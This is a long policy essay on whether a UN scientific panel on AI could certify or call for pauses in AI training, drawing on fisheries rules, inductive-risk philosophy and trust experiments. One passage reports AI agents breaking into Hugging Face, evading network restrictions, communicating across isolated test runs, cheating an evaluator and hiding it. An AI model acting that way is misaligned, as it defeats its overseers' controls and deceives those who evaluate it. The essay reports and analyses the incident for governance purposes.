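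One remedy is for governments to make the consequences of a panel's vote gradual, as in the second step of the ICES rule. Between the trigger and the limit, the advised fishing pressure falls gradually, so a 5 percent error in the estimated stock size changes the advice by 5 percent and few people have much to gain from disputing it. Governments might similarly reduce the largest permitted training run by 5 percent for every vote above 20, so that 26 votes would bring a 30 percent cut, 27 votes 35 percent and 40 votes a complete halt.

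A gradual rule would remove most of the pressure on the twenty-seventh member. But it would also make a complete halt depend on unanimity, and it assumes that risk falls in proportion to the size of a training run, which nobody has shown. If the danger instead rises abruptly at some threshold, the rule would protect the public less well than it protects the panel from lobbying.

### No agreed limits to report on

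Governments have so far given the panel very little to measure. Their most recent opportunity to set conditions was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" and of shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

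Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a framework would be a natural place for pause conditions. The year will end shortly after the start of the General Assembly session in which governments may reconsider the panel's terms, so they could settle both matters together.

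Governments that were unwilling to set common risk limits in a voluntary declaration will find it even harder to accept limits that could halt their own companies' work. They may settle for a vague condition, such as "an unacceptable risk of losing control". The panel would then have to decide what was unacceptable, a choice that governments were supposed to make.

### Whether the panel could know in time

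The panel has worked quickly by the standards of international science. Its members wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about six weeks, and it came out on 1 July 2026 with figures through May. Ressa said that in this field May "already feels like a while ago". The next annual report is due in May 2027, so for most of a year the panel's latest full assessment will be based on evidence from the spring of 2026.

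Thematic briefs are faster. The only one so far, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Its summary dates the agents' activity to between May and July 2026. They got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The brief came out on 21 September, two months after the companies disclosed the incident and about four months after the activity began.

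Even then, the panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. That was sensible, given how little anyone knows, but if governments had agreed to stop training when the probability of losing control exceeded 1 percent, they could not have learned from the brief whether to stop. They would do better to choose an observable condition, such as agents breaking into another company's computers without instructions, although the panel could report such an event only after it had happened.

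Governments could allow for the delay by setting the condition some way short of the real danger, as ICES does by placing its trigger above its limit. The size of the margin depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose agents become dangerous once they can complete software tasks that take a person 100 hours. The panel needs four months to report that a model has met the condition, and governments need another three to enforce a halt. At the doubling time of four to seven months that the panel cites, the length of task AI can complete would grow over this delay by a factor of 2 at the slower rate, and by

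2^(7÷4) ≈ 3.4

at the faster one. Governments would have to set the condition at 50 hours in the first case and about 30 in the second.

The margin would have to be wider if progress sped up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If the doubling times in the example were half as long, the condition would have to be set between 9 and 25 hours. A wide margin means companies would have to stop building systems that might have been safe and useful for some time yet. It also makes the condition harder to defend, since a government that wanted to continue could truthfully say that nobody had shown a 9-hour system to be dangerous.

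Fisheries scientists have an easier task than an AI panel. Cod stocks change a lot from year to year, but yearly assessments can keep up, and a stock may still recover if ministers act a year late.

### Who holds the evidence

A faster panel would still depend on what developers let it see. Ressa told the July briefing that only the developers can observe how their systems behave in the real world, and that "everyone else gets what they choose to share". She said they also set their own risk thresholds and that nobody outside verifies them. For the September brief, the panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and other research, and did not examine the agents itself.

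The problem is worse for a condition on development than for one on release. Bengio pointed out at the briefing that companies use internal versions of their models, which outsiders cannot try, to write the code for the next generation. A halt that took effect only when outsiders could test a model would come after the company had finished training it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows how much an outside evaluator can currently establish. Anthropic gave METR more access to internal data than most outsiders receive, and METR used it to estimate how much the company's progress had accelerated. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But a panel that read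 the published version could not check METR's conclusion, so it would have to trust METR in order to certify that a model had met a pause condition.

A pause condition would also give companies a new reason to disclose less. When OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, they risked embarrassment but not a halt to their work. A company that expected its own report to trigger a halt might investigate less thoroughly or describe its findings more mildly. The panel's findings would then become less reliable as governments began to depend on them.

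Governments faced a similar problem in fishing, because a skipper who throws fish overboard has little reason to record it. ICES therefore bases its estimates of discarded fish mainly on observer schemes rather than skippers' records. The equivalent for AI would be evaluators inside the companies, with a legal right to test unreleased models and a duty to report incidents. They could show confidential evidence to a few panel members and publish only the result. This would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to take more on trust. A government whose companies had to stop would surely ask to see the evidence.

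### Whether resolution 79/325 allows it

The UN panel could probably play a modest version of this role under its present terms. Resolution 79/325 limits it to existing research, but it can synthesise tests that others have published. The September brief is a useful precedent because the panel used company disclosures and METR's investigation in an assessment. If governments agreed on a clear condition and independent evaluators published their test results, the panel could report in a thematic brief that a model had met the condition.

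The resolution fits less well with a formal power to trigger a halt. To certify whether a condition is met, the panel would have to answer when governments need it to, but because it reviews research, it can answer only once somebody has done that research. On the evidence available in September 2026, the panel would often have had to write "We do not know whether any model meets this condition", and governments would need to decide beforehand whether to halt development in that case. The panel is also limited to non-military matters, so if a model trained for an army met the condition first, the panel would have no mandate to report it.

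Even if a new resolution assigned the panel to report whether the pause conditions are met, the panel would still lack the evidence to do so. Most of the largest AI clusters are in the United States, and the General Assembly cannot make American companies open their laboratories. The US government would have to require that, and it opposed the panel's appointment.

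## Whether scientific findings can be kept apart from recommendations

Bengio's defence of the rule against recommendations assumes that a panel can separate truth from preferences, and so does the plan in which governments set pause conditions and a panel reports on them. Some philosophers of science reject this assumption because they think anyone who states a finding has already judged how bad it would be to be wrong.

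If scientific findings cannot be kept apart from value judgements, both AI panels make such judgements every time they publish. Someone who wants a panel to call for a halt could then argue that doing so would not compromise its neutrality, because it was never neutral.

### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version of the argument in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has four steps:

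1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide when they have enough of it.
3. How much is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so scientists have to make ethical judgements in order to do science.

Rudner pointed out that people want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

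A little algebra shows how the costs of error set the standard of evidence. Suppose a panel is considering the sentence "Developers can keep this model under control" and believes it with probability p. If the sentence is false, publishing it does harm A, because governments relax when they shouldn't. If it is true, withholding it does harm R, because governments restrict a safe product. Publishing does less expected harm than withholding if

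(1 − p) × A < p × R, which is the same as p > A ÷ (A + R).

If false reassurance and false alarm are equally harmful, the panel should publish a reassuring statement when it is more likely true than false. If false reassurance is 99 times as harmful, the panel should wait until it is 99 percent sure. The panel can't use computer science to decide which ratio is right. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised in July to weigh evidence "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", but giving both errors equal weight is also a value judgement, and someone who thinks a missed catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm would disagree with it.

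Under the formula, and with the same harms, the panel should publish the opposite sentence, "Developers cannot keep this model under control", as soon as it thinks there is more than a 1 percent chance that the sentence is true. But a panel that asserted something it thought 98 percent likely to be false would be deceiving governments, however good its motives. So the harm a mistake would do can justify asking for more evidence than usual, but not asserting something the panel doesn't believe.

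Heather Douglas, who did most to revive Rudner's argument, drew a similar limit in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She argued that scientists, like everyone else, have a duty to consider the foreseeable harm their mistakes could cause. Values may therefore help them decide whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient, which she called an indirect role. At that stage, values may not play a direct role, as reasons to believe the claim. For example, a toxicologist may demand strong evidence before declaring a chemical safe, but may not declare it dangerous because she wants it banned.

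Douglas also showed that these judgements begin long before anyone writes a conclusion. In an earlier paper she described a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic by-product of industry. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. A panel that later reviews the study may see only the totals.

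### Reporting probabilities, or hedging

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, rejected the first step of Rudner's argument in 1956. He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. Someone who plans to inject children needs to be surer that it is safe than someone who plans to inject animals, and the scientist who tests the batch may not know who will use it. An international panel is in a similar position, since its readers include governments with very different plans for AI.

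Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 70 percent, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70 percent. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That may be true of a scientist thinking alone, but a panel has to write its findings down. Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientists who advise policymakers usually have to translate their beliefs into a cruder scale, and that values affect the translation. On the IPCC's scale, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent. If the IPCC's estimates ran from 60 to 70 percent, it would have to decide whether to use the word, and might reasonably consider which mistake would do more damage.

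The panels have no good estimate of how likely the worst outcomes from AI are. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote the UN panel's September brief on outcomes such as human extinction: "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report likewise recorded only that experts disagreed about loss of control. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

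If a panel in this position followed Jeffrey's advice strictly, it could report little except the spread of opinion. It could publish each member's estimate, but governments might mistake forty guesses for a measurement. If it published no figure, some governments would act as though the probability were zero. The panel therefore has to judge which misunderstanding would be worse, even when it reports only that no reliable estimate exists.

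Gregor Betz, a German philosopher, proposed a different solution in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for example by replacing "The sea will rise by a metre" with "A rise of one metre cannot be ruled out". People rely on many facts this secure, such as that the Earth is round, without first weighing the consequences of being wrong. Betz concluded that scientists who state their uncertainty openly can inform policy without making the value judgements Rudner thought unavoidable.

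Hedging suits a panel that has no probabilities to report, but well-hedged sentences can leave opposite impressions. "Nobody has shown that humans will lose control of AI" and "Nobody has shown that humans will keep control of AI" are both beyond reasonable doubt at present. A panel that prints only one of them says nothing false, but it has chosen what to emphasize on grounds other than the evidence.

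The practical effect of a statement like "Nobody has shown that humans will keep control" depends on who carries the burden of proof. It would be enough reason to stop training if the law required developers to show that a model was safe before they trained it, but not if regulators had to show that the model was dangerous before they intervened. Bengio asked the Security Council to put the burden on developers. Governments decide where the burden lies, so a panel can publish the statement without taking a side.

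### The brief of 21 September 2026

A brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a good test of whether findings can be kept apart from recommendations in practice. It covers the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out without a human directing each step. The panel says in its online summary that it reviewed approaches from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options, "[r]ather than issuing recommendations".

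The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), follows Betz's method of hedging on the largest question. It describes both a severe loss of control and continued control as uncertain. The subheading, however, gives only the worrying side, that halting this incident does not ensure control over more capable systems.

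The panel abandoned this method in a later passage. It first wrote that it was an open question whether today's safeguards would work once agents could understand and plan around them. It then restated this "in simple terms" as "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which changed a claim that safeguards might fail into a claim that they are already failing. The incident itself was evidence of present failure, and the panel could have used it to defend the stronger claim. Instead, it presented that claim as a simpler version of the weaker one.

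The press release also quotes a panel member, the AI engineering researcher Qinghua Lu, as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The statement was not formally the panel's view, but the panel sent it to journalists under its own letterhead.

Journalists differed in how they reported the brief. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) described it as a warning throughout. A story by the UN's own news service, reprinted as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), said in both its title and its opening sentence that the panel was calling for change. It also replaced the phrase "traditional model of safeguarding" with "current firewalls". In July, UN India's *AI explained* had presented the panel's first report under the subtitle "Why the world needs to act now". The panel can hardly expect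 newspapers to separate its findings from calls for action when the UN's own writers combine them.

The press release does not use the words "precaution" or "precautionary". A precautionary argument needs the premise that governments should act before they are sure of a danger. The panel's refusal to treat uncertainty as reassuring does not supply that premise, though some readers may have seen a precautionary argument in it. A government could agree with everything the panel wrote about uncertainty and still decide that the benefits of more capable agents were worth the risk.

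Panel members used different tones on the day of the release. The press release describes the possibility that agents adopt goals of their own as an "insidious and grave concern". Asked at an event in New York about a former Anthropic employee's warning of human extinction, Joelle Barral, a member who works at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* also reports that Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. All three statements are compatible with the same evidence. How frightening to make that evidence sound is a separate decision, and the mandate gives no guidance on it.

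### Misalignment or corporate misconduct

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson, AI policy researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, think the panel favoured certain remedies before it discussed the options. The panel could have examined many other incidents first, but it chose one involving AI agents and treated it mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning a mismatch between a system's goals and its makers' intentions. They think this made technical solutions seem natural. In their view, the system worked as OpenAI had built it. The company gave agents a fixed goal and removed the legitimate ways of reaching it, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would have started with who built and deployed the agents, and with the company's legal liability for the damage.

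Tucker and colleagues object partly to the panel's wording, such as its statement that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to help the group. They argue that text produced by a language model shows what was plausible given its training data and input, and is not evidence of intention. This raises the same problem as Douglas's borderline slides, because someone has to decide whether an agent's written message counts as evidence of a goal. If they decide it does, the incident looks more like misalignment.

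The panel has published no reply to this criticism, but its own work partly answers it. The critics quote a note in which the panel says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The press release names overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. In July the panel had written that the "primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", in a passage on systems that influence people, quoted by Tech Policy Press.

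The panel also described civil liability as an established way to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity, and listed difficulties in applying it to advanced AI. A court would have to establish what caused the harm and what reasonable care would have been, and the losses might be more than one company could pay. This last difficulty is a serious problem for relying on liability alone, because a company that could cause damage far exceeding its assets has too little to lose. Tucker and colleagues can answer that liability gives governments a reason to act now, without first settling a dispute about extinction.

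The critics have a stronger case about emphasis. The press release, which is all that many officials will have read, doesn't mention liability or give any example of stopping an activity. Lu listed incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards as lessons from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. But aviation regulators also ground aircraft, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. A panel that draws on aviation for options could describe grounding, and what was required to lift it, without recommending the same for AI models.

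A brief built around liability would also have been slanted, towards courts and compensation. Manushya Foundation had made nearly the opposite complaint in July, accusing the panel of "gesturing at a bland conclusion without actually ever landing on one". No choice of case or vocabulary would satisfy all these critics, but the panel could lessen the problem by explaining why it chose a case and by analysing the case both as a failure of the agents' training and as a failure of the company's management.

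### Six sentences, graded

The six sentences below come from the panels or their members and are ordered from most descriptive to most prescriptive. Ressa's remark is from the July press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

| Sentence | Who wrote or said it | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur" | International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Descriptive | Reports what experts believe about loss of control |
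| "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." | UN panel, July 2026 | Descriptive, with a hidden standard | Depends on how often a method may fail and still be "reliable" |
| "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" | UN panel, September 2026 | Descriptive, but alarming | Makes a factual claim through a metaphor that is hard to test |
| "Realizing the full benefits of AI while minimizing its risks requires good governance." | UN panel, July 2026 | Conditional | States what an aim requires, though almost everyone shares the aim |
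| "The risks ... are too high" | Ressa, July 2026 | Evaluative | Says that a level of risk is unacceptable, but not what to do |
| "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones" | Lu, September 2026 | Prescriptive | Says what people should do |

The order does not match how controversial the sentences are. Almost any government could accept Lu's, because it leaves open which safeguards to adapt and who should pay for them. The sentence about reliable methods is formally a finding, yet it matters far more than Lu's to a debate about a halt. The conditional sentence is the least specific of the six, because any government could describe its own policies as "good governance". If the panel had written "requires licensing" instead, the sentence would have been much more controversial, even though its grammar would have been the same.

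Ressa's sentence is the hardest to classify as a finding or a recommendation. Its phrase "too high" compares the risks with what might justify them, and governments disagree about that comparison. The sentence contains no instruction, so a lawyer could argue that it is not prescriptive. But a panel that adopted it as a finding would settle most of the question that the General Assembly left to governments.

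### A line the panels could use

A workable test for a finding is whether a government could accept the sentence and still refuse to act without contradicting itself. A government can agree that reliable methods of control are lacking and carry on anyway, because it values the benefits or fears a rival. But it can't agree that the risks are too high and also hold that they are worth taking, or agree that "we need" new safeguards and also hold that nobody needs them. By this test, the first four sentences in the table are findings and the last two are recommendations, or close enough that a panel should leave them to its members.

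The test also works for statements about a halt. "No developer has shown that it can reliably stop its most capable agents" is a finding, provided the panel defines "reliably". "If governments required such proof before training, they would have to stop the training of these agents" is a conditional finding, and a government could accept it and still not require the proof. "Training should stop" and "Continuing to train these agents is unacceptable" both fail the test.

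Rudner showed that scientists consider how bad a mistake would be when they decide whether to assert something. They can do this without also deciding what governments should do about their findings, which requires weighing delayed treatment for patients, military rivalry and much else. Making the first judgement gives a panel no authority to make the second, so it is a mistake to argue that a panel might as well call for a halt because it was never neutral.

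Values still influence the findings that the test permits, and the test can't detect a series of true sentences that all support the same recommendation. In the September brief, the panel observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Two days later, Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Few readers of the panel's finding would be surprised by Bengio's recommendation. Disclosing the influence of values helps more here than careful wording. For instance, where members disagree about whether an agent's messages reveal a goal, the panel can give its conclusion under both readings, as a study of dioxin could report tumours with and without the borderline slides.

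Inductive risk causes the most trouble when a panel's finding automatically triggers a halt. Suppose the members must report whether a model has met a pause condition, and each puts the probability at 30 percent. One member thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a needless halt. By the earlier formula, that member should report the condition as met at any probability above 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10 percent, and so votes yes. Another thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50 percent, and so votes no. They agree about the evidence and vote differently only because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

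Governments can prevent much of this by setting the standard of proof along with the condition. English law does this for its courts. A judge in a civil case must decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, while a jury in a criminal case must be sure of guilt. Governments could likewise tell a panel to report that a model has met a condition if members think it more likely than not, or they could set a lower threshold, such as a chance above 10 percent. Members would then no longer have to decide how many needless halts are worth one avoided disaster, though they would still have to judge borderline evidence, and some might let their politics influence their estimates.

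## Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

The claim that calling for a halt would destroy a panel's neutrality is partly a prediction about how people would react, which researchers can test. In several experiments, people read a statement by a scientist who either only reported findings or also made a recommendation, then rated how much they trusted that scientist. Scientists who recommended a policy usually lost little or no credibility. A journal that endorsed a presidential candidate lost a great deal of credibility, but only among the other candidate's supporters. Most of these experiments were about climate change or health, and none were about AI.

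### Scientists who recommend a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known of these experiments in 2017. According to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*, 1,235 people took part online. They read about an interview with a fictional Dr Dave Wilson. The researchers told some participants that he was a climate scientist and others that he was a television station's chief meteorologist. His statement had six versions, ranging from a neutral report that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million to an argument for a specific policy, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants or building more nuclear plants.

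Wilson's credibility fell only when he argued for nuclear power, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the fall as slight. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* quotes the researchers as finding that most of the messages had "no significant effect" on trust in Wilson or in climate scientists generally. His credibility did not fall when he argued for limits on coal plants, which is just as specific a policy, so people seem to have objected to nuclear power more than to a scientist having an opinion. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the publisher's announcement of the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but said they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to ignore the repercussions of what they say.

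Some of the same researchers then varied the policy. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested 2,453 American adults, who read a short newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another added a proposal that most people accept, such as signs about hand washing to prevent flu, and a third added a contested proposal, such as compulsory flu shots. Participants rated Wilson on nine traits, including competence, honesty and concern for society, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 8. The figures below are from *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which revised the results after the researchers found errors in their data. Each is the change in Wilson's score compared with the version that only described the danger.

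| Topic | Widely accepted proposal | Contested proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 |

Only four of these changes are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level: both changes for severe weather, the gain for the accepted climate proposal, and the loss for compulsory flu shots. Even the largest, Wilson's loss for compulsory flu shots, is modest at about 0.27 standard deviations. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores were spread, was 1.42.

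The contested proposal on severe weather was to restrict building along the coast. Like compulsory flu shots, it would limit people's freedom, yet Wilson gained credibility by making it. Beall and colleagues suggest that a vaccine mandate feels more personal because it applies to everyone, while few people own coastal property. To most of the public, a ban on training larger AI models might seem more like the building restrictions, because it would directly bind only a few companies and people could keep using existing chatbots. Governments that host those companies would be like the coastal landowners, whose reactions the researchers did not report separately.

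Readers of the piece on compulsory flu shots were less likely to think that Wilson wanted to inform or serve the public, and more likely to suspect political motives. On all four topics, people noticed when he was trying to persuade them, but those who noticed did not trust him less for it.

The results that show no effect are weaker evidence than they seem. About 200 people read each version, so each figure in the table has a margin of error of about 0.28 either way. The contested climate proposal could have lowered Wilson's score by more than a quarter of a point without the researchers detecting it.

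A more recent experiment in the Netherlands found a small benefit. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, showed 996 people a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he gave only the facts, while in the other he also told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers rated the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because they thought him more sensitive and caring, although every group's average score was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. Few people strongly oppose garden plants, however, and the researchers suggest repeating the test on a more controversial subject.

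Disruptive protest may not reduce trust in scientists much either, at least among a friendly audience. The Psychologist reports an experiment by Ronald Friedman with 303 psychology students in New York, in which disruptive activism did not reduce a scientist's credibility. This is weak evidence of how a government sceptical of a halt would react.

### What people say they want from scientists

Survey evidence also suggests that the public tolerates advocacy. In 2021 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published a survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany. One of her colleagues wrote in Scientific American that most respondents wanted climate scientists to become more politically engaged. According to a summary by van Sebille and colleagues, 74 percent of the Americans and 70 percent of the Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies.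 Respondents considered a hypothetical scientist who did so less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more likely to act in society's interest.

Seeming less objective is a greater problem for a panel that has to serve rival governments than for a campaigning professor whose motives people still respect. A government may consider the panel's members honest and well-meaning and still think they are on the other side.

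The largest survey covered 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, found moderately high trust in scientists, averaging 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 23 percent of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. A little over half agreed that scientists should be more involved in policymaking, while 21 percent disagreed and about a quarter took no side. Conservative and right-leaning people were less keen.

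Those answers are about scientists in general, whom the questionnaire defined as people who study subjects such as medicine, physics, economics and history. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises earlier research for assuming that all scientific occupations are alike. It is especially doubtful that the answers apply to AI researchers, because many leading ones work for companies that sell what they study. In earlier work that Beall and colleagues cite, people trusted university scientists more than privately funded ones.

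People may also approve of advocacy in principle but resent it when they dislike the advice. *An anchor in troubled times* describes German surveys that suggest a related tension. About 56 percent of respondents agreed that political decisions should be based on science when asked about climate change in September 2019, and 81 percent agreed when asked about Covid-19 in April 2020. But the share who agreed that "It is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose. Many Germans apparently wanted politicians to listen to scientists and scientists to stay out of politics, which is close to the division of labour that Bengio defends.

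### A journal endorses a candidate

In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how this affected trust in the journal. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about Nature's new visual design. He compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations.

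| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

A drop of 0.85 standard deviations is large enough to move someone with average trust down to about the 20th percentile. Among Biden supporters, only the gain in the first row was statistically significant.

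The loss of trust also changed what people did. Zhang let participants choose whether to get articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants from Nature, the Mayo Clinic (an American hospital group) or news websites. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37 percent asked for Nature's articles. Reading about it lowered that share by 14 percentage points. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so these people were turning down information relevant to their own health. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

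Individual scientists also lose credibility when they make political statements. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) examined Twitter posts by 98,000 scientists and found a good deal of political content. They also asked Americans to judge fictional academics with different political views. In the first experiment, 1,700 people rated each academic's credibility from 1 to 10, according to the University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds*. Another version of the paper puts the total across the experiments at 4,000 members of the public and 135 journalists. Participants found politically neutral academics the most credible, and academics with stronger posts lost more credibility.

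### Why the results differ

Zhang explains why his results differ from Kotcher's using a scale, proposed by Donner, that ranks scientists' public statements by how much they depend on values. Reporting a finding ranks low, supporting a specific policy ranks higher, and urging a political tactic, such as joining a protest, ranks near the top. Zhang counts telling people how to vote as a tactic. A call to halt AI development belongs with the policies in Kotcher's study, because a panel would be asking governments to adopt a measure rather than asking voters to remove a president.

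That is reassuring for supporters of a call, but the scale does not explain why Wilson lost credibility when he advocated nuclear power but not when he advocated limits on coal plants. The audience's opinion of the policy clearly also matters. If a halt became the policy of one party or one bloc of countries, a panel that called for it might provoke the same reaction as Nature's endorsement, even if it never mentioned a politician.

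Averages can hide such a reaction. Trump supporters made up 39.5 percent of the people Zhang compared, so the average effect on the belief that Nature was well informed was

0.395 × (−0.85) + 0.605 × 0.11 ≈ −0.27.

This equals the average effect, in standard deviations, of advocating compulsory flu shots on Wilson's credibility. A researcher who reported only that average would have called the damage modest and missed a severe loss of trust in one group. Beall and colleagues found few significant differences by people's politics, but with about 200 people per version they could have detected only large ones. Van Sebille and colleagues found a small split even over gardens, with readers who worried little about climate change rating the advocate somewhat lower than the neutral professor and worried readers rating him higher.

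The effect of advocacy on trust also depends on what people expect. Before showing people anything, Zhang asked how likely they thought it was that Nature had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of it. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney with a similar result. A persuasive message lowered readers' trust in climate scientists if they believed that such scientists generally aim to inform, and raised it if they believed that they generally aim to persuade.

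The UN has said publicly that its AI panel does not prescribe policy, so a call for a halt tomorrow would come as a shock. The panel would probably lose less trust if the General Assembly first changed its mandate in public and explained when the panel might make such a call. But calls rare enough to be informative could hardly become familiar enough to avoid damaging trust.

All the experiments described here measured reactions to a single message, usually within minutes. Zhang does not know how long the distrust lasted. Repeated calls might do less damage each time as people got used to them, or they might persuade people that the panel had become a campaign group. An experiment with one newspaper piece is also weak evidence about the effect of a long record of advocacy like Bengio's.

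A panel may also lose some trust even if it recommends nothing. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that a scientist's political image and credibility can depend on which risks the scientist talks about. Zhang leaves open whether Nature would have lost as much trust if it had criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic without endorsing his opponent. If an alarming report on AI already makes a panel look partisan, adding a call to halt might reduce trust only a little further.

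### From readers to governments

A panel needs the cooperation of governments, its own members and AI companies, and the public's reactions are an imperfect guide to theirs. A government might lose an industry by accepting a panel's call, a risk that participants in these experiments did not face when deciding whether to believe Dr Wilson. Its officials could therefore call the panel biased in public while still trusting the science in private. But officials also have advisers who can check a report's evidence, and they may care less about its tone than someone who has read three sentences of a newspaper article.

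*Exploring perceptions of credible science among policy stakeholders* (2016) found that groups involved in policy disagreed about what counts as expertise and what makes a scientist trustworthy. It also raised the question of how funding affects credibility. Some officials might therefore worry more about the UN panel's links to donors who financed AI companies than about whether it makes recommendations.

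Kotcher, Beall and van Sebille all tested advocacy by individuals. Eos noted that people might have reacted differently if the advocacy had come from an institution. Zhang tested an institution, Nature, and found by far the largest effects, but Nature had endorsed a politician, so his experiment can't show how much of the damage was due to Nature being an institution. Trust in US scientists also fell, though by less, which suggests that one panel's call could reduce trust in other bodies. Zhang doubts that this would happen with less famous journals. Each of the two AI panels is unusually exposed to a loss of trust in the other, however, because Bengio helps to lead both.

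Most of the experiments also took place in the United States, where trust in scientists is more partisan than it is elsewhere. Cologna and colleagues found no clear relationship between left–right politics and trust in scientists in 41 of the countries they surveyed. In some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. For a UN panel, the most important divide may be between countries with large AI companies and countries without them, and the divide between American partisans is a rough substitute for that.

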